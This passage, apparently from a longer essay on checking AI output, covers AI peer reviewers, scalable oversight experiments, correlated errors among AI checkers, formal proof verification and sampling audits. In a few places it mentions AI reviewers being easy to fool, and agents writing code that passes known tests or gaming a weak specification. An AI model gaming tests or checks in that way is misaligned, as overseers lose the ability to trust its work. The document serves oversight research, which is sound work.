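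Boboris defends the cap by arguing that AI removed the natural limit on how many papers a person could write. Before that, moderators could deal individually with the few people who wrote far more than others. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

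Avasthi (2026) objects that "human bandwidth" now limits how much science people can put on record, however much research they do. Researchers whose agents run analyses overnight can go from a question to a result in days, and she thinks they should share more work in progress, including failed experiments and single figures. She also thinks the submission cap is badly targeted, because it counts rejected papers and applies to everyone, although Dietterich blames a few people. She adds that a paper mill can get around the cap by rotating who submits, because co-authors aren't counted.

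The first objection is correct as a description, but some human limit always existed, and readers have one too. The other two objections partly offset each other. If a paper mill can rotate its submitters, so can an honest laboratory, and 24 papers a year is a generous allowance for one person. The cap is therefore likely to restrict honest authors only mildly and to let some dishonest ones through.

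Early figures are consistent with a cap that only partly limits submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. Because October is a day longer than September, the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent, somewhat less than the recent trend. One month is too little to judge by. But a limit per person can hold down the total only if the number of people submitting stops growing, and anyone with an AI model can now become an author.

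Avasthi would rather have machines moderate. She proposes that authors attach their data, code and a record of what their AI tools did, and that software check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers with a complete trail would go through quickly. Jack Lawrence and colleagues proposed a similar rule for clinical trials, with the same advantage that a trail is harder to fake than a paper. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that there is no shortage of possible tools. The work is in testing and deploying them, and each has a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools improve and users adapt to the site's defenses.

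### Conferences try AI reviewers

Reviewers began using AI without waiting for permission. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from a detection program that classed 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Using AI reduces reviewers' work, but it gives the conference less useful reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites 2026 research which found that fully AI-generated reviews give papers similar scores and fail to distinguish good papers from bad ones.

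AAAI tried using AI reviews openly. Biswas and colleagues built a system that read each of the 22,977 papers in five passes, one each for its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The system could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI gave no score or recommendation.

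The organizers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

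These ratings need some discounting because people chose whether to answer. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and they supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors whose papers had just been rejected may have rated their human reviewers unfairly. It is more telling that 46.6 percent of committee members thought the AI had raised problems a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4 percent thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught. If both judgments are right, the AI is more useful as an addition to human reviewers than as a replacement. Yet only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

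Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-error test. A model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, one per copy, and a second model judged whether each review had found the error. For comparison, they gave the same papers to a model with a single instruction to write a review.

| Kind of error | Found with a single instruction | Found by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
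| Argument ("story") | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system found more than twice the share of errors that *BMJ* referees found in 2008, but the errors, the fields and the ways of counting were all different, and nobody gave these altered papers to human referees. The test also counted only the errors found, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score 100 percent and be useless. This is why the survey respondents' complaints about nitpicking matter. The system also left some errors it had found out of its final review, a weakness it shares with abstracts. The pass that looked for problems of significance found 53 percent of them, but the finished review mentioned only 45 percent.

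Other evidence is less encouraging. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference on computational linguistics, using the conference's own instructions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The gap is partly due to Verma giving the models no target for how many papers to accept, while a conference has limited room. A model that scores every paper too high could still rank them correctly. But a model that accepts nearly everything would filter out very little for an overseer who asks it, one item at a time, whether some work is good enough.

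Comparisons with human decisions can also make a machine reviewer look better than it is. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated reviewer matches human decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another, using the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as its standard. By that standard, the human reviewers rejected 52 percent of the papers that counted as acceptable. Matching them is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that the machine can find errors.

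Authors will also try to please whatever reviews their work. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that AI reviewers are easy to deceive. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which had AI agents review 60 of the ICLR papers, found that their opinions also vary less than people's do. The two weaknesses make each other worse. An author can show a draft to the same AI reviewer fifty times for a few dollars, which isn't possible with a human referee. If all the AI reviewers judge papers in similar ways, a paper that gets past one will probably get past the rest.

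Repeated feedback can be useful. According to ICML, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private comments on about 4,500 papers before the deadline for the 2026 conference, usually within half an hour. Most authors presumably used these to correct real mistakes. But if the same tool both helps the author and decides the outcome, nobody can tell whether the author fixed the problem or learned to hide it.

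Randomized trials should provide better evidence. In the one NeurIPS designed for 2026, the conference randomly assigns whether a participating reviewer handles each paper alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with a model that gives more structured guidance. Unlike a survey, this will separate the effect of the AI from differences between reviewers who choose to use it and those who don't.

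Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes a plan by Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson to go further and let AI alone review simpler studies, including cross-sectional surveys and systematic reviews, with people checking a random sample. Surveys may be a reasonable place to start, but systematic reviews seem riskier, because doctors act on their conclusions and hundreds of them have relied on trials that journals later retracted.

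### Critics, debate and the overseer who already knows the answer

An AI reviewer is an example of what scalable oversight researchers call a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's work so that a person can judge it. Debate, in the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, goes further by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws in it. The judge would then only need to follow the argument, which is easier than working out the answer.

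Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which debate did better. But the consultant in those experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. The paper also cites a finding that judges became less accurate as such a consultant grew more capable, because it persuaded them more often, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

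A real overseer, by contrast, usually knows the model's answer and knows that the model is right most of the time. Researchers call this open consultancy, since the model argues for the answer it chose. Trusting the model is then a hard strategy to beat. Recchia and colleagues tested two ways of helping people do better.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few knew these subjects, and participants working alone were right 55 percent of the time. They then questioned a model that had answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose to 71 percent, but stayed below the model's 75 percent because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

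Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but they did not improve significantly more over their own first guesses. They did clearly better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, an earlier study with weak models as judges also found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy but helped when the model under oversight was wrong.

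The second study gave people more time and more money. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, read GPT-4's answer to each, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help. Those who had it scored 73 percent and the others 74 percent, and experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

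More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have found support for part of its argument and taken this as support for the conclusion. Bonuses of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes, so extra checking time can make an overseer worse at spotting the errors that matter.

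Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied about three times as much. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 58 and 50 percent. The sample is very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the answer pulled everyone toward the model's own 75 percent, helping the weakest judges and holding back the best.

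Current models are right far more often than GPT-4, which makes the problem harder because people have better reason to trust them. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they went beyond one exchange with the model. People probably answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Their advantage over the model alone shrinks as models' knowledge comes to cover everything their overseers know. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

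Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong. An overseer who accepts everything is right 990 times. With a critic's help, she catches five of the wrong answers but also rejects 1 percent of the correct ones, or about ten, so she is right only about 985 times. Her accuracy has fallen, but if the ten wrong answers include sabotaged tests or security holes, catching five of them is well worth rechecking ten good ones. This makes the result on arguments for both sides more promising than it looks from the overall scores.

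A laboratory that uses critics should therefore test them as the *BMJ* tested its referees, by planting errors, and should also count false alarms. It should choose the critics itself, so that the system under review has no influence over who reviews it. Where possible, the overseer should record her own judgment before she sees the model's answer, because once she has seen it, even an honest search for mistakes may leave her more convinced that there are none.

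## Duplicate calculation and machine-checked proof

### Two calculators and a comparer

Eighteenth-century navigators relied on tables that gave only numbers, with no argument they could assess as a referee assesses a paper's. To find his longitude, a navigator measured the angle between the moon and the sun or a star, then worked out what time it was in Greenwich when the moon stood at that angle. Printed predictions of the angles cut this work from about four hours to 30 minutes, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*. But he had no practical way of checking the predictions, and an error of a sixtieth of a degree in one of them could put his calculated position off by about 30 nautical miles.

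Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, began publishing the predictions in the *Nautical Almanac* in 1767. *Tabulating the heavens* (Croarken, 2003) describes the small network of people who calculated them. For each month, two people did the same calculations separately, and a third, the comparer, had the work redone wherever their results differed. Maskelyne's diary, in *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne*, contains tables he used to avoid pairing the same two people twice in a year. Many of the calculators lived hundreds of miles apart, which made copying hard, but two did once copy from each other. Copying defeats the check because comparing two sets of results can't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

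Maskelyne could not be sure who was doing the work. In 1773 he hired a preacher named John Edwards, but Edwards's wife, Mary, did nearly all the calculations, and she continued under her own name after John died in 1784. If Maskelyne had hired the couple to check each other, he might have paid for two calculations and received one person's work twice. Someone who buys two AI products can have the same problem if both run on the same model.

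Checking also cost more than calculating. During the Napoleonic Wars, a calculator earned £225 for a full almanac and a comparer earned £250. Two sets of tables and a comparison therefore cost £700, while one unchecked set would have cost £225.

### De Prony's logarithm factory

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used duplicate calculation on a larger scale. The revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with the metric system. De Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labor in pin-making and decided to produce the tables the same way. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes how he organized the workers in three tiers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis turned them into numerical instructions, and 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary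 arithmetic did the additions and subtractions.

The workers needed only addition and subtraction because de Prony used the method of differences. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. The next difference must be 9, so the next square can be found without multiplication, as 16 + 9 = 25. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but several levels of differences approximate them closely over a short range. The middle tier calculated a starting value and its differences, and a worker then filled in the next 200 or so entries.

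This arrangement also made the work easy to check. A worker's mistake at the tenth step, for example, carried through to the end of the run, where the last result should have nearly matched the next starting value. Comparing the two could expose a slip in any of 200 entries, but not an error in the formula itself.

De Prony's workforce was probably smaller than he claimed. In 1801 he wrote that he had 60 or 80 calculators, and in 1832 he wrote that he had 150 to 200. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, estimated from payroll records that there were never more than 20 or 25 at a time.

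However many of them there were, they did all the work twice and produced two handwritten sets of tables. Roegel found the sets nearly identical except for the first 10,000 logarithms. Where one has an error, the other almost always has it too. He infers that when two calculations differed, someone redid one of them until they matched. This made the sets the same without making them correct, and it removed disagreements that could have helped a later reader find the errors.

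The middle tier probably calculated the first 10,000 logarithms, and nobody compared the two versions carefully. In places, a comparison would have missed most of the errors. For the 105 numbers from 9,896 to 10,000, each version has 102 wrong values, but the versions differ on only 21. A comparer would have accepted the other 84 as correct, though at least 81 of them are wrong. Roegel suspects that the calculators left out a small term in a formula. The errors did no practical harm, because they are only a few units in the nineteenth decimal place and de Prony needed just twelve correct decimals.

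Both sets also contain a larger error, giving the tenth decimal of the logarithm of 1,082 as 8 instead of 7. De Prony trusted his tables so much that he declared the value in Henry Briggs's 1624 table wrong. His own volumes on sines and tangents give the correct digit for the same logarithm.

### Tables that shared their mistakes

Copying could spread an error far beyond a single office like de Prony's. When table-makers for the national survey of Ireland compared existing tables of logarithms, they found six errors that several apparently independent tables shared. A wider search found the same six in thirteen tables printed in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence, and in one printed in Chinese characters. The errors all seem to come from a table published in Gouda in 1628. A user who checked one of these tables against others would have become more confident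 in the wrong numbers.

People can also make the same mistake without copying. Two calculators working separately on a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society got the same wrong position for one star, and the man who examined the catalogue didn't notice. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong answer. He found the mistake by accident when he went over the calculation again.

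These stories come from an 1834 article promoting Charles Babbage's calculating engines. *Automatic Computation* points out that Babbage supplied most of the article's technical material, and he had an obvious interest in making human calculators look unreliable. The stories are good evidence that shared errors occurred, but they don't show how common those errors were.

### What a second checker is worth

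Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the errors in some material. If they work independently, they both miss *m*² of the errors. If their misses have correlation *r*, they both miss

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The correlation *r* is 0 if the two checkers miss errors independently, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If the first checker has missed an error, the chance that the second also misses it is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*), which rises from *m* when *r* is 0 to certainty when *r* is 1. Multiplying this by *m*, the chance that the first checker misses an error, gives the formula for the chance that both miss it.

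With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent of the errors, compared with 4 percent if they were independent. One checker alone would miss 20 percent, so the second catches 40 percent of what the first missed, instead of the 80 percent it would catch if the two were independent.

| Each checker misses | Both miss if *r* = 0 | Both miss if *r* = 0.25 | Both miss if *r* = 0.5 |
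|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.51% |

Correlation between checkers' misses matters more as the checkers get better. If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, a correlation of 0.5 triples the share that gets past both, compared with independent checkers. At a miss rate of 1 percent, the same correlation multiplies that share by about fifty, from one error in 10,000 to one in 200.

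### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Developers often have one AI model check another's work, so how much their mistakes overlap is a practical question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap on multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of the questions by chance. They therefore used

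κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance figure assumes two independent models with the same accuracy. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, and the measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, models will become less independent as checkers as they become more accurate.

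Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model's 67 percent, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51 percent.

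*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. On a benchmark with three wrong options per question, two models that both answered incorrectly would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. Two closely related Llama models picked the same one 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models.

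Voting among models can't correct a mistake that most of them make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably made the result worse, though it would be hard to know which models to exclude without an answer key.

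AI forecasters also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Surprising events probably don't explain the whole gap, because they make every sensible forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. The 0.77 is a correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors, so it can't simply replace *r* in the formula above.

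Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report the most directly applicable measurements in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used a version of the same formula that lets the two checkers have different miss rates, and tested 15 models on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its text and from its internal activity, using simple classifiers. The correlation of errors across models was about 0.25 for the text verdicts and 0.28 for those read from internal activity.

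People often suggest using a checker from a different developer. With one type of classifier, this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family. That seems right for the models they tested. The formula implies that each accepted about a fifth of the false claims, and at that rate about half of the shared misses would occur even if the errors were independent. If each checker missed 1 percent, nearly all of the shared misses would come from correlation, and making the second checker more independent would help more.

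Adding checkers has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

They also let an overseer who doesn't know the right answers prove that two models share errors. She shows each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, she can be certain of 6 shared errors. In the other 4, the models accept only the false claim, so she can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

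Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find, much as de Prony's staff removed useful disagreements by making their sheets match. A better approach is to use a different method for the second check, which table-makers already knew made a second calculation more convincing. For a mathematical argument, a proof checker differs from a human or AI reader about as much as a check can, because its result doesn't depend on whether a step looks plausible.

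### Proofs too long for their referees

Mathematicians needed such a check before AI began writing proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are somewhat like prime numbers in arithmetic. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, and it fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles.

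Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part depended on a long, unfinished, unpublished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this substantial gap only in 2004, with two volumes totaling more than 1,000 pages. The theorem turned out to be right, though mathematicians had relied on an incomplete proof for two decades. Referees had checked the individual articles, but checking that the articles together proved the theorem was a much larger job.

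The referees for a proof of the Kepler conjecture admitted more openly that they could not fully check it. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales, who had help with the proof from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced it in 1998. It combined about 300 pages of argument with a lot of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years, they said they were 99 percent certain that it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

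The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. By then Hales had started a project to verify it formally, which he and about twenty collaborators finished in 2014. Formal verification means writing a proof in so much detail that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians write the definitions, the statement and each step in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results.

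The kernel checks every step by the same rules, however long or tedious the proof is. A proof that is ten times longer takes more computer time but needn't take more of a person's attention. The result of the check also doesn't depend on the author's honesty or reputation. The method was impractical for most mathematics because writing a formal proof took so much work. Hales's team spent over a decade on theirs.

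### Proofs written by AI

AI has removed much of that work. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settle a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs on November 23, 2026.

The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant of a large matrix. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both proofs have Lean versions, so mathematicians didn't need a team of referees to check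 every step before accepting the result.

The same method works for software, because a statement about what a program can or cannot do is also a mathematical statement. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, because a program can't be proved free of a fault it has. For comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

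Ordinary testing is much weaker than proof because a test only shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input that its statement allows. An agent that knows the tests can write code that passes them and fails on other inputs. It can't get such code past a sound proof checker, provided that it controls neither the checker nor the statement it has to prove.

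### What people still have to check

That statement is called the specification, and getting it right is the main job left to people. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. An honest programmer would understand this without being told, but an AI system that developers reward for completed proofs may well find the program that returns an empty list before it finds one that sorts.

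The specifications in Anthropic's project are useful but narrow. For example, the proof for a library for RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the library is safe with several threads or that it calculates the right answer. A summary that calls the library "verified" would omit these limits, just as the summaries of the dulaglutide trial omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

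Mathematical specifications are usually easier to check, because the definitions are standard and many people know them. A mathematician who wants to rely on the VP ≠ VNP result can read the formal statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than a proof. The kernel has already checked the steps of both proofs, but if the two companies wrote their formal statements separately, comparing the statements could reveal a mistake in a definition. This would apply Maskelyne's method to a page or two instead of the whole work, with the usual risk that both writers misunderstood the problem in the same way.

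The checking software also has to be trustworthy. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean lets authors add axioms or leave placeholders for missing proofs. These problems are manageable, since a program can list the axioms a proof depends on, and people can run the proof through a second checker. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and they can then use it to check any number of proofs.

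People may also want to understand a result, and a proof checker cannot do that for them. In July 2026, Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about an example found with the AI model Fable. According to the conjecture, if a function built from polynomials maps a space to itself, and a certain determinant calculated from its derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse it. The example shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

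Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader can calculate the determinant and then find two different points that the function sends to the same place, which shows that the function has no inverse. But this does not explain why the example works or whether similar ones exist, which mathematicians need to know before they can use the idea elsewhere. A correct proof that nobody understands is still valuable, though it is a bit like the code at Anthropic that nobody keeps a complete mental model of. People can rely on it as it stands but may struggle to change it.

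### Which AI output qualifies

Duplicate calculation caught careless slips well and cost about three times as much as an unchecked table. It worked badly when people copied each other, used the same faulty formula or were prone to the same mistake. Getting a second opinion from another AI model has the same strengths and weaknesses. Before an overseer treats two approvals as much better than one, she should measure *m* and *r* by planting errors and put those values into the formula.

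Formal proof is a much stronger method, and the one least affected by the volume of AI output. If a machine can check every step quickly and completely, an overseer can accept 10,000 proofs almost as safely as one. But she still has to read what they prove. At ten minutes per specification, reading 10,000 would take her about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. She benefits most when one specification covers a lot of work, as when agents write many versions of a program that must all meet the same requirement.

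Machines can now check formal proofs of clearly stated theorems, and can check software against a precise specification. Some answers need no formal proof because they are easy to test, even though they are hard to find. For example, anyone can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, or check that a timetable never puts two classes in one room at the same time.

Most other AI output cannot be checked this way. Tests only partially check ordinary code that has no specification. A program can recalculate the average of 500 experiments, but no proof can establish that an agent ran them honestly or that they measured the right thing. Summaries, forecasts and judgments about whether a research idea is promising cannot be proved correct either. A proof that a model will not deceive its users would be very useful, but nobody knows how to write that claim as a precise specification,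 let alone prove it. The overseer still has to choose which of these outputs to examine herself.

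## Sampling and audits

When no proof checker can verify the outputs, an overseer can inspect a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are faulty.

### How many items to check

Suppose that a share *p* of the items in a pile are faulty. A random item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random items are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find at least one faulty item with probability *c*, the overseer needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms gives

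*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For example, if 5 percent of the items are faulty and an auditor wants a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, she has to check 90 items, because ln(0.01) / ln(0.95) is about 89.8.

This assumes that she recognizes every faulty item she opens. If she notices only a share *d* of them, *pd* takes the place of *p*, and the number of checks rises steeply:

| Share of items that are faulty | Checks needed if she notices every fault | Checks needed if she notices a quarter |
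|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 72 |
| 5% | 90 | 367 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,840 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 18,419 |

If 5 percent of items are faulty, ninety random checks will almost certainly find at least one fault, whether there are 10,000 items or ten million. But they will miss most of the faults. If 500 of 10,000 items are faulty, 90 checks will find about four or five of them. Sampling therefore works mainly as a test of the process that made the items, and the overseer still has to fix that process.

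If she finds nothing wrong, she can use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the fault rate. The limit is the rate *p* at which *n* checks would have a 5 percent chance of all being clean, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 90 clean checks, she can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3.3 percent. If she notices only a quarter of the faults, the limit rises to 12/*n*, or about 13 percent. A clean sample is therefore much weaker evidence when nobody knows what share of faults the inspector catches.

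### Duplicated images and failed replications

The largest samples of scientific work come from checks of papers already published. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) covers 20,621 papers from 40 journals. All the papers mentioned the Western blot, a technique that produces an image of dark bands showing which proteins a sample contains. Bik searched the photographic images in every paper by eye for the same picture presented as the result of two different experiments. Her two colleagues then checked everything she flagged, and a paper counted only if all three agreed.

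Of the papers checked, 782, or 3.8 percent, contained duplicated images. In 230 of these, the same picture appeared twice, which could easily be a mistake in assembling a figure. In 356, the copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in another 196, parts of an image were copied or covered up. An honest mistake is a less likely explanation for these two groups.

The true rate of bad images is probably higher. Bik and her colleagues couldn't calculate how many duplications she had missed, and they didn't look for images reused from other papers. The sample was also not strictly random, since for most journals they took the first 40 or 50 search results from each year. A rate from one part of the literature also seems to be a poor guide to another, since later counts in other groups of papers range from 6.1 percent in one journal to 40 percent in *High prevalence of articles with image-related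 problems in animal studies*, which covered research on a type of brain hemorrhage.

Papers with duplicated images also clustered by author. Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by people listed first or last on 559 flagged papers, and 11.1 percent contained duplicated images. By the formula, a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such paper requires checking 119 random papers from the original collection, but only 40 by these authors. An overseer who finds a fault should therefore look next at other work from the same source. She has to keep the two samples separate, though, because the 11.1 percent doesn't estimate the general rate.

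The rate was lowest, at 0.3 percent, in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects the images in all manuscripts before publication. Sampling is unnecessary once checking every item takes little enough effort. The American Society for Microbiology has since adopted image-screening software, as *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes.

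Finding out whether a result is true takes far more work than looking at an image, because someone has to repeat the study. The best-known early attempt was a 2015 project by the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats found one in the same direction. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* notes that this project and several later ones chose highly cited or influential papers, so their replication rates may not apply to ordinary papers.

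SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, began with a random sample instead. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The replication part, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), started from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, of which 1,500 were eligible for replication. The teams completed replications of 164. For 49.3 percent of these papers, the replication gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original papers.

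The sample started out random but became less so, because teams took on papers that matched their interests, skills and equipment. Psychology made up 24 percent of the original papers and 35 percent of the completed replications. The published margin of error, about five and a half points either way, accounts for chance but not for this kind of selection. An overseer could easily introduce the same problem by drawing 100 agent runs at random and then setting aside the ones that are hard to follow, which would leave her with an estimate for only the easy ones.

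The result also depends heavily on what counts as a success. Thirteen ways of judging the replications gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication, both of typical size, often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. The criterion also mattered in a smaller project, reported in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, where 56 percent of 25 replications gave a significant result but only 28 percent also found an effect of compatible size.

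Still, the overall replication rate has been fairly stable. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, it was 56 percent in the United States, where most of the original studies took place, and between 41 and 50 percent in France, Switzerland and India. With failure rates near half, anyone could have discovered a problem by repeating seven randomly chosen studies. Measuring the rate took hundreds of researchers, and even they could say little about any study they hadn't repeated.

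### Summaries and spreadsheets

The number of checks matters less if each one is shallow. John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, showed this with clinical trials submitted for publication. He already had a test for published summaries. Randomly assigned groups of patients should differ in traits such as age and weight only by chance, so groups that are much too similar or too different suggest a problem. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, his use of this test in 2012 prompted an investigation of one researcher that led to 172 retractions.

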